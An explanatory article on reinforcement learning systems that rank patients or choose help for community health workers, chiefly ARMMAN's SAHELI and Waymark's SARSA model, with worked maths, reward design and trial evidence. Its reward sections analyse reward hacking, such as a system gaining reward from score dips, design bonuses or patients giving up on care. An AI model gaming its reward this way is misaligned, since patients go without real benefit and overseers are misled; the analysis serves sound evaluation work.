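# Reinforcement learning that ranks patients for community health workers: what can go wrong and how programmes check it

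## What does a system that ranks patients for health workers do?

Community health workers are trained workers, usually not doctors or nurses, who reach patients by phone, at home or elsewhere in the community. Their programmes tend to have more patients than the workers can contact, so someone has to decide each week who gets a call or visit. Staff usually decide from experience or work through a list in order. A few programmes have given part of the decision to software that uses reinforcement learning or a similar method. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions whose results arrive over time.

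Most of the published evidence concerns two systems designed for different problems. SAHELI chose which mothers in India should get a phone call from ARMMAN, a charity in Mumbai. Waymark, a company in San Francisco, has built models for care teams that look after patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes.

### Twenty thousand women a month, a thousand calls a week

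ARMMAN started a free service called mMitra in 2013. Women who sign up get short automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care on their phones once or twice a week, in a language and time slot they choose. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which describes how SAHELI went into service, reports that about 22% of the women drop out within three months. To win some of them back, health workers phone them, explain what the messages are for and fix practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date or a time slot when somebody else has the phone.

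At the time of that paper, about 20,000 women were joining each month, and the health workers could make 1,000 of these live calls a week, or roughly 4,300 a month. Even if no woman got a second call, nearly four in five would never hear from a health worker. Choosing women at random would waste many of the calls, because some women will go on listening without a call and others have given a number that doesn't work.

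### One woman, week by week

Take an invented woman, Meena, who is five months pregnant and has just joined. Reinforcement learning describes her situation with a handful of terms.

Meena's *state* is whatever the system records about her that matters for the decision. In SAHELI, she is "engaging" in a given week if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The *action* is what the programme does about her that week, either a live call or no call. The *reward* is the number the algorithm is built to maximise over time. SAHELI counts 1 for each week Meena is engaging and 0 otherwise. (The next section covers whether listening is the right thing to count.) A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "call Meena whenever she has stopped listening".

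What happens to her next is partly chance, and four *transition probabilities* describe it. Suppose Meena's look like this:

| Chance that Meena listens next week | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| She is listening this week | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| She is not listening this week | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The model assumes that these four numbers are enough to describe a woman's listening. If two women both missed this week, they are in the same state, even if one had listened faithfully for the previous five months and the other has hardly ever listened. This is crude, but it keeps the number of estimates small, which matters when few women have ever had a call.

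The last term is *discounting*. A call this week may keep Meena listening for months, and the algorithm needs a way to add those months up. It multiplies each later week's reward by a further factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, so that the total is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, listening next week counts as 1, the week after as 0.9, and the tenth week as about 0.39. With γ = 0, only next week counts.

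### Many women and a fixed number of calls

If calls were free, the programme could work out the best policy for Meena on her own and do the same for everyone else. The difficulty is that a call to Meena is a call that somebody else doesn't get. The standard model for this is the *restless bandit*. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit: each patient is an arm that the planner may or may not pull. In the classic bandit problem an arm that nobody pulls stays as it was. Here the arms are restless, because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone rings them. If $a_i$ is 1 when woman $i$ gets a call and 0 when she doesn't, the constraint in every week is

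$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N \le K,$$

where N is the number of women and K the number of calls the staff can make.

Solving this exactly is impractical at any realistic size. Thirty women, each either listening or not, have more than a billion possible joint states, and mMitra had many thousands of women. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects to find an efficient exact method.

The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way round this in 1988: put a price on leaving each woman alone, and look at her separately from all the others. Imagine that the programme receives a subsidy λ (lambda) for every week in which it does not call Meena. With no subsidy it would call her, provided calls do some good. With an enormous subsidy it never would. Somewhere between lies the amount at which calling and not calling are worth the same. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions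 and Deployment*, their review of the whole SAHELI project, define the *Whittle index* as the smallest such subsidy:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

Here $Q_\lambda$ is the total discounted reward, subsidies included, that the programme can expect if it takes the given action now and the best available actions afterwards. The more a call is worth, the larger the subsidy needed to justify forgoing it. The system computes the index for every woman, and the K women with the highest values get the calls.

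The index has a very simple meaning when only next week counts. Write $p_0$ for the chance that a woman listens next week without a call and $p_1$ for the chance with one. Not calling is then worth $p_0 + \lambda$ and calling is worth $p_1$. The two are equal when

$$\lambda = p_1 - p_0,$$

so the index is the rise in her chance of listening that the call brings.

Suppose the staff have one call left and three women to choose from.

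| | No call | Call | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lata, listening now | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Meena, not listening | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rekha, not listening | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The index ranks Meena first. With no call, the programme can expect 1.05 of the three women to listen next week. Calling Lata raises that to 1.10, calling Rekha to 1.08 and calling Meena to 1.35. Rekha is the most likely to be lost, but she ranks last because a call would barely change her chance of listening. Some people will find that uncomfortable, and a later section discusses whether they should.

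A call can also affect later weeks, because a woman who starts listening again may keep it up. If Meena gets no further calls, the expected difference between her listening next week and not listening is 1 in that week, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in the following week, discounted by γ, 0.60² in the week after that, discounted twice, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.6γ), or about 2.17 when γ is 0.9. A call raises her chance of listening next week by 0.30, so it is worth 0.30 × 2.17, or about 0.65 weeks of listening. In the two-state model this is exactly her Whittle index, as long as a call helps her more when she has stopped listening than when she hasn't, which is true of Meena.

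Staying power can reverse an order. Take two other women who are not listening, and for whom the same condition holds:

- A call lifts Sunita's chance from 0.20 to 0.50, as it does Meena's, but she rarely keeps listening for long: after a week of listening, her chance of listening the next week is only 0.30. Her index is about 0.33.
- A call lifts Farida's chance from 0.20 to only 0.40, but once she listens she carries on with probability 0.90. Her index is about 0.54.

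Sunita would get the call if only next week counted, but Farida gets it over a longer horizon. Accounting for later weeks is the main thing a sequential method adds to a one-off prediction of who will respond to a call, and how much it adds depends on how well anyone can estimate those probabilities.

The index policy is a heuristic, so it can miss the best plan. Theorists have shown that under certain conditions it approaches the best plan as the number of patients grows. It also needs little computation, because the search for the right λ runs separately for each type of patient.

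### From registration form to phone call

In the real programme, nobody knows Meena's four probabilities. She has just enrolled and has no listening history. Most of the engineering in SAHELI goes into estimating them, and Verma and colleagues describe the steps in their deployment paper.

Health workers register women at hospitals or door to door and record details such as age, education, income, language, stage of pregnancy and phone ownership. The telephone company then logs how long each woman listens to each message.

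The researchers estimated the probabilities from records of ARMMAN's earlier studies. These records covered many weeks without a call but very few with one, which was too little data to estimate four probabilities for each woman. The team therefore grouped women whose listening followed similar patterns in weeks without a call. They tried between 1 and 100 groups and chose 20. Each group has one set of four transition probabilities, pooled over its members. These probabilities are used to calculate two Whittle indexes for the group, one for women who are engaging and one for women who are not.

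The whole programme therefore uses 40 scores, one for each combination of cluster and state. Two women in the same cluster and state are tied, and the choice between them is random when there aren't enough calls for both. The clusters are also based on how women behave without a call, while the index depends on what a call changes. If two women stop engaging with the messages at the same rate but only one would respond to a health worker, the clustering does not separate them.

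The system assigns a new woman to a cluster using only her registration details. This was the least accurate step. The average error in the predicted no-call probabilities was 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, where always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. Waiting for six weeks of listening data reduced the error only to 0.37 or 0.38. The team kept the version that doesn't wait, partly because it spread women more evenly across the clusters. When most women fall into one large cluster, most of the ranking is random.

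At the start of each week, the software produces the list. It leaves out women who have listened to nothing for six weeks, since many of them turn out to have a wrong number or not to be pregnant. It also leaves out women who had a live call recently. The researchers first set the minimum gap between live calls at three weeks. But in pilot tests, a first call turned 30% of non-listeners into listeners, while a second call three weeks later did so for only 20%, so the researchers and ARMMAN's staff lengthened the gap to 12 weeks.

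The longer gap made the index much slower to compute, because the model had to track how many weeks of the gap remained. The team therefore calculated the index as if the gap never ended, which made the computation 25 times faster. They justify this by arguing that discounting shrinks rewards after the gap towards nothing. How true that is depends on the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0.5, a reward 12 weeks away counts for almost nothing, but when γ is 0.9, it keeps 28% of its value.

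A phone app then divides the list at random among the health workers, according to how many hours each has that week. Each worker sees the women assigned to her, with some information about each, and tries each number up to three times. She decides what to say on the call, because the designers chose to automate the selection but not the conversation.

The team later trialled a different way of learning the probabilities. In the original approach, a model learns to predict transitions as accurately as it can, and the index is then calculated from its predictions. Verma and colleagues point out in the 2026 review that accuracy is the wrong target, because a mistake about a woman who would never make the list doesn't affect who gets a call, while a small mistake near the cut-off does. In *decision-focused learning*, a neural network still predicts the four probabilities, but it is trained to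 raise the total listening that the resulting calls would have produced. The training estimates that total for untried policies by reweighting past records, a technique called *off-policy evaluation*.

### How many mothers, and is it still running?

SAHELI was in use from April 2022, and the project behind it ended in the summer of 2025. Verma and colleagues report that it reached more than 350,000 mothers, well short of the team's forecast. In the deployment paper, the team wrote that SAHELI had reached about 100,000 women and was on track to reach a million by the end of 2023. At 20,000 enrolments a month, about 420,000 women would have enrolled in the 21 months from April 2022, so the team must have expected the programme to grow a great deal.

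The number of women "reached" is also easy to mistake for the number called. At 1,000 calls a week, 100,000 calls would take almost two years, but the deployment paper came out within a year of the launch. The same rate gives about 170,000 calls for the whole period to mid-2025. Unless the calling budget rose steeply, 350,000 must be the number of women the system chose from. Milind Tambe and Aparna Taneja, who led the work at Google, use the figure that way in *Making every call count*, where they write of "the 350,000 mMitra participants", nearly half of whom tended to stop listening after the first few weeks.

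It is less clear whether ARMMAN still ranks women for calls. The programme's web page from early 2025, ARMMAN's *mMitra*, describes the prediction model as "now integrated" into the service. ARMMAN's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026) mentions that Google handed the bandit model over to the charity "for further scale up". A later version of the web page, ARMMAN's *mMITRA*, describes the model in the past tense and discusses new models for Kilkari, the much larger government messaging service that ARMMAN runs. Those new models await the health ministry's approval.

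The programme around the model has also changed. In Mumbai, mMitra has become MaMitra, which works through public hospitals and concentrates on high-risk pregnancies. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) for January to March 2026 gives the number of women reached in those three months as 15,889, fewer than mMitra used to enrol in one month. The AI tools it describes are all chatbots. ARMMAN does not state in any of these documents that it has switched SAHELI off. The ranking probably lapsed when the project ended and the service changed, but this is an inference from what the documents leave out.

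### Waymark's model: which kind of help

At Waymark, care teams that include community health workers look after Medicaid patients whom a separate prediction model has already flagged as likely to need acute care, meaning an emergency department visit or a hospital admission. These patients often have several problems at once, and a health worker with limited time has to decide which to tackle first. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,175 of these patients in Virginia and Washington. Their average age was 34.5. About half had been to an emergency department in the previous six months, 38% had depression and 27% had unstable housing.

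The model chooses among nine actions:

- support with substance use, mental health or a chronic condition;
- assistance with food, housing, transport, utility bills or childcare;
- watchful waiting, which means doing nothing new for now.

Waymark's model recommends a kind of help for each patient, whereas SAHELI selects which patients should receive a particular kind of help. Waymark's model doesn't include a weekly budget or competition between patients, so it could recommend housing assistance for 500 people on the same day even if the team can only manage 50.

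The model recommends only one action at each decision. Basu and colleagues designed it this way to avoid having too many combinations of actions. In discussing their results, however, they credit the model with recommending housing help and chronic-condition support "concurrently" for patients with breathing problems in bad housing, which it could do only by recommending one and then the other.

### SARSA

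The learning method is SARSA, named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Where SAHELI first estimates how patients move between states and then computes a plan, SARSA skips the first part. It keeps a running estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total discounted reward that follows when a patient in state $s$ gets action $a$, and corrects it after every step in the record. The standard update rule is

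$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ the patient's next state and $a'$ the action taken next. The bracket compares two estimates of the same thing: the old one, and a newer one that has the benefit of one more step of real experience. The learning rate α (alpha) says how far to move towards the newer one.

Suppose the reward is −1 for an acute care event and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. For a patient with asthma and a damp flat, the estimate for housing assistance is −0.50. The record shows that the team gave housing assistance, no acute event followed, and the team moved on to chronic-condition support, which has an estimate of −0.30 in the patient's new state. The new estimate for housing assistance is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.30) = −0.27, so the old one moves a tenth of the way towards it, from −0.50 to −0.477.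 If the patient had gone to the emergency department and everything else had stayed the same, the new estimate would have been −1.27 and the old one would have dropped to −0.577. After many thousands of these corrections, the model recommends the action with the highest estimate.

At Waymark, a patient's state covers demographics, illnesses, social needs, past hospital use and past help from the team. There are far too many possible states for a table of values, so a neural network takes the state as input and returns nine values, one per action. Waymark's reward is also more complex than the one above, and a filter blocks actions that the designers consider unsafe for the patient.

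SARSA differs from related algorithms in the $a'$ in its rule, which stands for the action the team actually took next. The better-known Q-learning algorithm instead uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not anybody took it. Basu and colleagues regard SARSA's approach as a safety advantage because the values reflect how care teams actually work, and they expect this to keep the recommendations close to established practice. The values do reflect how teams work, but the recommendations can still depart from established practice, because the model recommends whichever action has the highest value, even if staff hardly ever take it.

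### Learning from records alone

In standard reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trying different actions and measuring the results. With patients, this could mean withholding housing help from a sick person to measure the effect, so health programmes tend to use *offline learning*, which means learning a policy only from records of past decisions. SAHELI's 20 clusters and all of Waymark's values came from such records.

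SAHELI then went into service, and its makers tested versions of it on women in randomised trials. The published SARSA study used only past records, and no care team acted on the model's recommendations. Basu and colleagues trained the model on 70% of the patients, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 318. A second model, trained on the same programme's data, simulated how those 318 patients would have fared under the recommendations. All six authors work for Waymark.

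Records show what followed the action that staff took, but not what would have followed the eight they didn't take. If staff have often tried an action on all sorts of patients, an algorithm can learn something about it. If they have hardly tried it, the neural network extrapolates, and the data can't correct a bad extrapolation. Waymark's model has this problem. Staff had chosen substance use support in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, but the model recommended it in 26%. Basu and colleagues reviewed charts where the two differed and found that the model often identified substance use behind symptoms of anxiety or depression. That may well be right, and a fifth of these patients did have a substance use disorder. But while this is evidence that patients needed support, it provides very little evidence of what the support would have achieved, because the records contain almost no cases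 of anyone receiving it.

A second problem is that the records may leave out some of the reasons staff chose an action, and more data of the same kind does not fix this. For example, if staff offer housing assistance mainly to people who are about to lose their homes, and these people visit emergency departments more often than others with or without help, the records will link housing assistance to emergency visits. An algorithm that lacks some of the information staff had may then rate the assistance as a poor choice. Basu and colleagues adjusted for the patient characteristics they had on file, but acknowledge that unrecorded ones could still bias the result. Their model recommended housing assistance in 3% of cases, compared with the 10% in which staff had given it, and food assistance in 1%, compared with 9%. Perhaps staff had been giving too much of both, or perhaps both went to the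 people in the worst trouble and so look less useful in the records than they were. It isn't possible to tell which from the records.

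## What is the system rewarded for, and does the reward track health?

Everything an algorithm learns from past records is about the reward, a number its designers choose. Health itself would be hard to use as the reward because nobody can measure a mother's health every week over the phone, and many of the benefits of good care take years to appear. Both programmes therefore base the reward on something easier to record that they expect to change with health. SAHELI uses listening and Waymark mainly uses emergency visits and hospital admissions, but either measure can change while health stays the same.

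### Thirty seconds of listening

SAHELI's reward is 1 for each week in which a woman is engaging and 0 otherwise. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a model in which the reward depends only on a woman's current state. A week of listening earns the same reward whichever woman listens, and whether or not a call caused it.

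The total can rise without anyone getting healthier. A phone can play a message to an empty room. If a husband keeps the family's only phone and answers it, the call counts as his wife engaging, though this may still do some good if he passes the advice on. Because the reward depends on a cut-off, a woman who goes from listening for 25 seconds to 35 adds a full point, but going from 35 seconds to the end of the message adds nothing. The messages also repeat their advice, and hearing it for the third time counts as much as hearing it for the first.

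The algorithm can do little to bring these things about, since it only chooses whom to call. But it can favour women whose listening is easy to change. ARMMAN's staff were unhappy with the result, and in interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they said the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications. ARMMAN scores each woman's risk from 0 to 3, with a point each for little schooling, a low income and not owning the phone. A large share of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. These women tend to have other people and services to turn to, so getting them to listen matters less, but the reward does not account for this.

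### Waymark's reward, term by term

The reward that Basu and colleagues built for the SARSA model has several parts. Their article describes the parts in words and gives no weights, although the code is public. As a formula, the description amounts to something like

$$r = -aE + b\,(R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}) + c\,R_{\text{before}}(1-E) + dM - eV$$

Here $E$ is 1 if the patient has an acute care event in the period and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the patient's risk score. $M$ is 1 if the action matches the patient's main area of risk, and $V$ is 1 if the action breaks a safety rule. The letters $a$ to $e$ are the weights.

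The penalty for acute care events, $-aE$, is the main component of the reward. Emergency visits are a reasonable sign of trouble, but they also depend on whether people can get to a hospital. A patient with no car and nobody to mind the children may stay at home with chest pain, and the reward is then the same as if she were well. It is also the same if she dies at home, because the reward has no term for death. Patients also need some emergency visits, but the penalty is the same whether or not a visit was preventable. According to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026), a later Waymark study, good primary care might have prevented about 40% of Medicaid patients' visits.

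An algorithm could learn from this without anyone intending it. Suppose transport assistance helps people reach both their clinic and the emergency department. In the records it may look worse than an action that left them stranded. (Spending has a similar weakness as a stand-in for need, which a later section covers.)

Credit for a falling risk score, $b\,(R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}})$, gives the algorithm something to learn from when no acute event occurs. But the score is calculated from a patient's file, which can change for reasons unrelated to health. The model that Waymark uses to select patients draws on diagnoses, past hospital use, prescriptions and how regularly patients take their medicines. If the reward uses this score or a similar one, the score can fall because an old emergency visit has dropped out of the period the model covers, or because someone has updated the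 medication records. Patients enter the programme when their scores are high, so many scores would fall even without the programme. Good care can also raise the score, as when a health worker gets a person with undiagnosed diabetes to a doctor and the visit adds a chronic condition and a prescription to the file.

The system is also rewarded for temporary dips in a score. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, if a score falls by 0.2 and returns to its old level ten steps later, the total discounted reward is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.13, before weighting.

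The system receives the prevention bonus, $c\,R_{\text{before}}(1-E)$, for every patient who has no acute event, and the bonus is larger for patients at higher risk. Some of this reward is for events the team did not prevent, because many high-risk patients would have stayed out of hospital anyway. Among patients with a 60% risk, four in ten would earn the system the bonus even if the team did nothing.

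The expected bonus from this term can also fall when a patient's health improves. If the bonus is proportional to risk, and the risk score is an accurate probability $p$, the expected bonus is $c\,p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Lowering a patient's risk from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore cuts her expected future bonus from $0.25c$ to $0.16c$. The expected penalty for acute events also falls, and this always outweighs the lost bonus if $a$ is at least as large as $c$. That is probably the case, but anyone adopting such a reward should check.

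The matching bonus, $dM$, rewards the model for choosing an action that fits the patient's main area of risk, as the designers define it. It doesn't depend on any patient outcome. If the bonus is a tenth of the penalty for an acute event, then, other things being equal, the model will choose a matching action over a non-matching one that would prevent nine more acute events per hundred decisions. The bonus also makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the hidden needs that the model seemed to identify in the chart review may only reflect the designers' own rule.

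The last term, $-eV$, penalises unsuitable actions, and a separate filter blocks some actions. Both rely on what is in the patient's file. No action can break a rule about a problem that nobody has recorded, so patients with thin records look safe to treat. Doing nothing presumably breaks few rules, so a heavy penalty could lead the model to recommend watchful waiting more often.

Basu and colleagues warn about reward hacking, where a system raises its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. They recommend monitoring for it once a system is running, but don't report testing for it in their study. They also acknowledge that a focus on acute care may miss patients' satisfaction and quality of life.

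A simpler reward avoids some of these problems. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025), which also uses Waymark's data, gives a negative reward for adverse events such as acute care visits and zero otherwise. The system has less to exploit because the reward includes no score or bonuses, but the problem of access remains.

In another Waymark study the substitution is easier to overlook, because the measure has "health" in its name. In *Measuring and reducing intervention misalignment in next best action selection*, Basu, Sheth and Patel count how often a patient gets an action other than the one with the largest expected "health gain", defined as a fall in the predicted chance of an acute care event within 90 days. Ignoring differences of less than two percentage points, they found a mismatch for 2.0% of patients under their new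 model and 27.0% under existing practice. With a one-point margin, the new model's figure rose to 81.3%, worse than existing practice. They flag this as a major sensitivity and argue that differences below two points are clinically negligible. They may be right, but the new model's advantage depends on that assumption.

### Fewer emergency visits also pay the bills

Waymark's service is free to patients and their doctors. Sheth and colleagues explain that it is funded through shared-savings contracts with health plans, in which savings from fewer emergency visits and hospitalisations pay for the health workers, pharmacists, therapists and overheads.

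Better Care Playbook's *Medicaid accountable care organizations* describes a typical arrangement of this kind. The payer sets a target for what a group of patients should cost. If their care costs less and the provider meets certain quality targets, the provider keeps a share of the difference. For example, if the target is $48 million, care costs $45 million and the provider's share is half, the provider receives $1.5 million. Some contracts also make the provider pay part of any overspend. Waymark describes its contracts with Medicaid plans as "risk-based".

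Most of the money goes to hospital care. *Evidence-Based Community Health Worker Program Addresses Unmet Social Needs* (Kangovi, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial of a different community health worker programme, in which a hospital admission cost Medicaid about $16,500 on average. The programme cost $568,000 and saved $1.4 million within a year, or $2.47 for every dollar spent. The whole saving came from fewer and cheaper admissions, since outpatient costs were slightly higher in the group with health workers.

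Waymark's reward and its revenue therefore depend on the same events. The advantage is that the company gets paid for real reductions in hospital use and would earn nothing from a model that only improved its own predictions. The drawback is that revenue can't serve as a separate check on the reward. If acute events fell because patients had given up trying to get care, the reward would rise, the health plan would save money and Waymark would get its share, while the patients would be worse off. The contracts' quality targets are the main financial protection against this, and how much they protect patients depends on what they cover.

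A reward taken from a payment rule can still track health. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding an algorithm for how quickly it brings a patient's chronic disease under control, with tiers calibrated to ACCESS, a US Medicare payment model. Disease control is a closer measure of health than a low hospital bill.

### Does more listening change what mothers do?

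Earlier studies of mMitra found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care, and one also found an effect on babies' birth weight. But SAHELI's calls only get women who already receive the messages to listen to some more of them. That extra listening could have a much smaller benefit than the service as a whole.

Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt to measure the system's effect on health in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*. They split 60,464 women into a group eligible for calls from health workers and a group that got none. Health workers called about 12,000 of the eligible women. Months later, ARMMAN phoned 6,448 new mothers who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own, and 3,376 answered its survey. The researchers then narrowed the comparison to 218 pairs, each matching a woman whose listening had risen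 by at least one quartile after her call with a similar woman from the group without calls. Selecting called women whose listening had improved should make the calls look more effective, but the researchers still could not establish a significant difference in health knowledge or behaviour.

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tried again with clearer questions. Their trial covered 34,453 women who enrolled in three monthly cohorts between October and December 2023. The researchers randomly split each cohort into halves, balanced for stage of pregnancy and recent listening. Between February and April 2024, the algorithm picked 4,495 women in one half for a single call each. It also picked 4,495 women in the other half as controls, and nobody called them.

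| | Called arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | no call made |
| Had not given birth before the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

(The paper's text gives the number of calls as about 12,000, which doesn't fit these figures and may be a leftover from the 2024 study.)

The survey ran from June to October 2024, and the interviewers did not know which women had received a call. To make the groups comparable, the researchers paired women from the same cohort whose Whittle indexes differed by less than 0.01.

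The calls did affect listening. Average listening rose by 3.6% in the called arm and fell by 8.5% in the control arm between the eight weeks before the call and the eight weeks after. The first three rows below show the health results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight from the first two cohorts. The fourth row comes from the same survey.

| Question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
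| Still taking calcium after delivery? | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery? | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| What was the baby's weight at birth? (score) | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |
| Should the baby be fed at night? (yes) | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |

The paper describes all three highlighted results as statistically significant. But the iron result does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other two look much weaker when we account for the number of questions.

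The paper's tables contain 22 comparisons. Even if the calls had no effect, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance, and two did. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0023. The smallest p-value is 0.008, so no result is significant after the correction. Bonferroni is strict when the answers are related, as some of these surely are. But no result is significant under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure either, even when the expected share of false findings among the significant results is allowed to reach 10%.

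Overall, the results slightly favour the calls. The called women did better on 15 questions and worse on 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time if each question were a coin toss. The night-feeding question has almost the same p-value as the iron question, but the difference is in the opposite direction, and it is not among the highlighted results.

The highlighted results also leave out the third cohort, which contained more than a third of the women and showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that these women were already listening more and so had less to gain. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also tracked the answers as the weeks of calls accumulated, and report that the p-values fell in weeks six and seven. The second cohort and the headline comparison both end at week seven. An appendix gives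 the results for all three cohorts together.

The two arms also differ in who remained. The researchers kept only women who had answered the health worker's call, which removed 1,026 of the 4,495 in the called arm. The control arm still included women who wouldn't have answered, because nobody had called them and so they couldn't be identified. Women who pick up may be keener on the programme or more likely to have their own phone. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which narrows the gap somewhat, but pairing women by Whittle index would remove the rest only if the index also captured who picks up. Dasgupta and colleagues dropped the women who didn't answer because they would dilute the effect, which is true, but keeping them would have preserved the benefit of randomisation.

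The result with the smallest p-value is for birth weight. The question gave mothers credit for answering that their baby weighed 2.5 kg or more, so a mother who correctly reported 2.3 kg got no credit. Dasgupta and colleagues present the result as evidence that mothers had learned their baby's weight, but it doesn't measure that. A separate question asked whether mothers knew the weight, and almost all of them did (99.1% of the control arm and 99.3% of the called arm).

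Read literally, the result means that fewer of the called women had small babies (16.4% compared with 23.4%). That would matter far more than better recall, but it would be a very surprising effect for one phone call. Given the other problems, chance or a difference between the groups is a more likely explanation.

Even a solid result would have left two questions open. The control women got no call, so the trial could not show whether the algorithm chose better than a random draw. Dasgupta and colleagues rely on earlier trials for that, which a later section covers. The trial also couldn't separate the effect of listening to the messages from the effect of talking to a health worker. Listening was about an eighth higher among the women who were called than among the controls, and calcium use was a quarter higher. The extra listening seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in calcium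 use, especially as the messages repeat the important advice. If the conversation itself raised calcium use, a reward that counts only listening misses part of what the calls achieve.

The calls may still be useful despite these results. The standard errors imply roughly 450 to 500 women in each arm of the main comparison. A trial of that size has a good chance of detecting a rise in calcium use only if the rise is about 8 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed a true gain of 3 or 4 points, which would be worth having across hundreds of thousands of mothers. The evidence for rewarding listening still comes mostly from earlier studies of the messages themselves.

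### Changing whose listening counts

Researchers using ARMMAN's data to design better rewards have mostly assumed that listening is the right thing to reward, and have studied whose listening should count for more. The methods below have been tried only in simulation.

Setting rewards by hand is difficult. Jain and colleagues tried an obvious fix for the staff's complaint about low-risk women. They gave each low-risk woman a reward of 0.3 whether she listened or not, so calling her could not increase the reward. High-risk women kept a reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. In the simulation, this shifted calls towards the high-risk group, but 388 of the 597 women in that group had no chance of ever getting a call, because the algorithm still prioritised those whose listening would increase most.

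Their alternative, called WHIRL, uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from decisions to a reward that would explain them. It has four steps:

1. A manager looks at a summary of who got calls over the past ten weeks and gives an instruction, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3".
2. The software rewrites the old records to fit, reassigning calls at random between the two groups. The result stands in for the decisions an expert would have made.
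3. It adjusts the reward for each woman and state until the Whittle index policy would be likely to make those decisions.
4. It simulates the coming weeks under the old and new rewards, and the manager accepts the change or gives a new instruction.

On records of 2,127 women, with 71 calls a week, WHIRL left only 7 high-risk women with no chance of a call. However, the effects on listening were small. When WHIRL followed an instruction to move calls from highly educated to less educated mothers, the less educated group got 25% more calls and listened 0.4% more. The method also produces separate reward values for each woman, so it would be difficult to explain why a particular woman's listening has the value it does.

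*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets officials make requests in ordinary English. Google's language model Gemini Pro receives the request and a list of what the programme knows about each woman, then writes candidate reward functions in code. The system trains a policy on each candidate and simulates it. Gemini then receives data on which groups listened under each policy, picks the candidate that best fits the request and starts another round from it.

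The researchers tested 16 requests on data from 7,668 mothers. For each request, they wrote the reward they considered correct and scored the results on a scale where 0 is as good as random calling and 1 is as good as a policy trained on their own reward. The language model's rewards averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without the second look at the simulated results. SAHELI's standard reward averaged 0.57, but every request asked to prioritise some group and the standard reward ignores groups, so this comparison is not very informative.

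One failure followed a request about "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. One of the first rewards Gemini produced also favoured women who could not read and women who took their calls in the evening. After Gemini was given simulated results, it produced a reward for women who used a husband's phone and had also enrolled through particular organisations. Today's language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but no model can recover a meaning that the request leaves out. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to check who benefits under each proposed reward before anyone uses it.

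Officials can't check a reward function well if they can't tell which of two is better, and comparing them is difficult because the consequences appear only after a simulation. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat such judgements as unreliable and train a language model not to become too confident in them. Their training data held 9,500 comparisons between reward functions, covering 190 requests. When they corrupted the comparisons with a noise level of 30%, their method's rewards beat the reference rewards 63.9% of the time, against 45.0% for standard training. With clean data, their method won only 35.3% of the time, against 55.0% for standard training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the comparisons and judged the results, with no input from health workers or mothers. The experiment therefore shows only how well one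 model can learn another's preferences.

Patients and communities could contribute too. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine their views with those of doctors. The model produces one score from a community description of a case and another from a doctor's description, then mixes the two using a single weight learned from feedback. In simulations, the weight moved towards the doctors when community feedback became noisier, and towards the community when the doctors' feedback became more biased.

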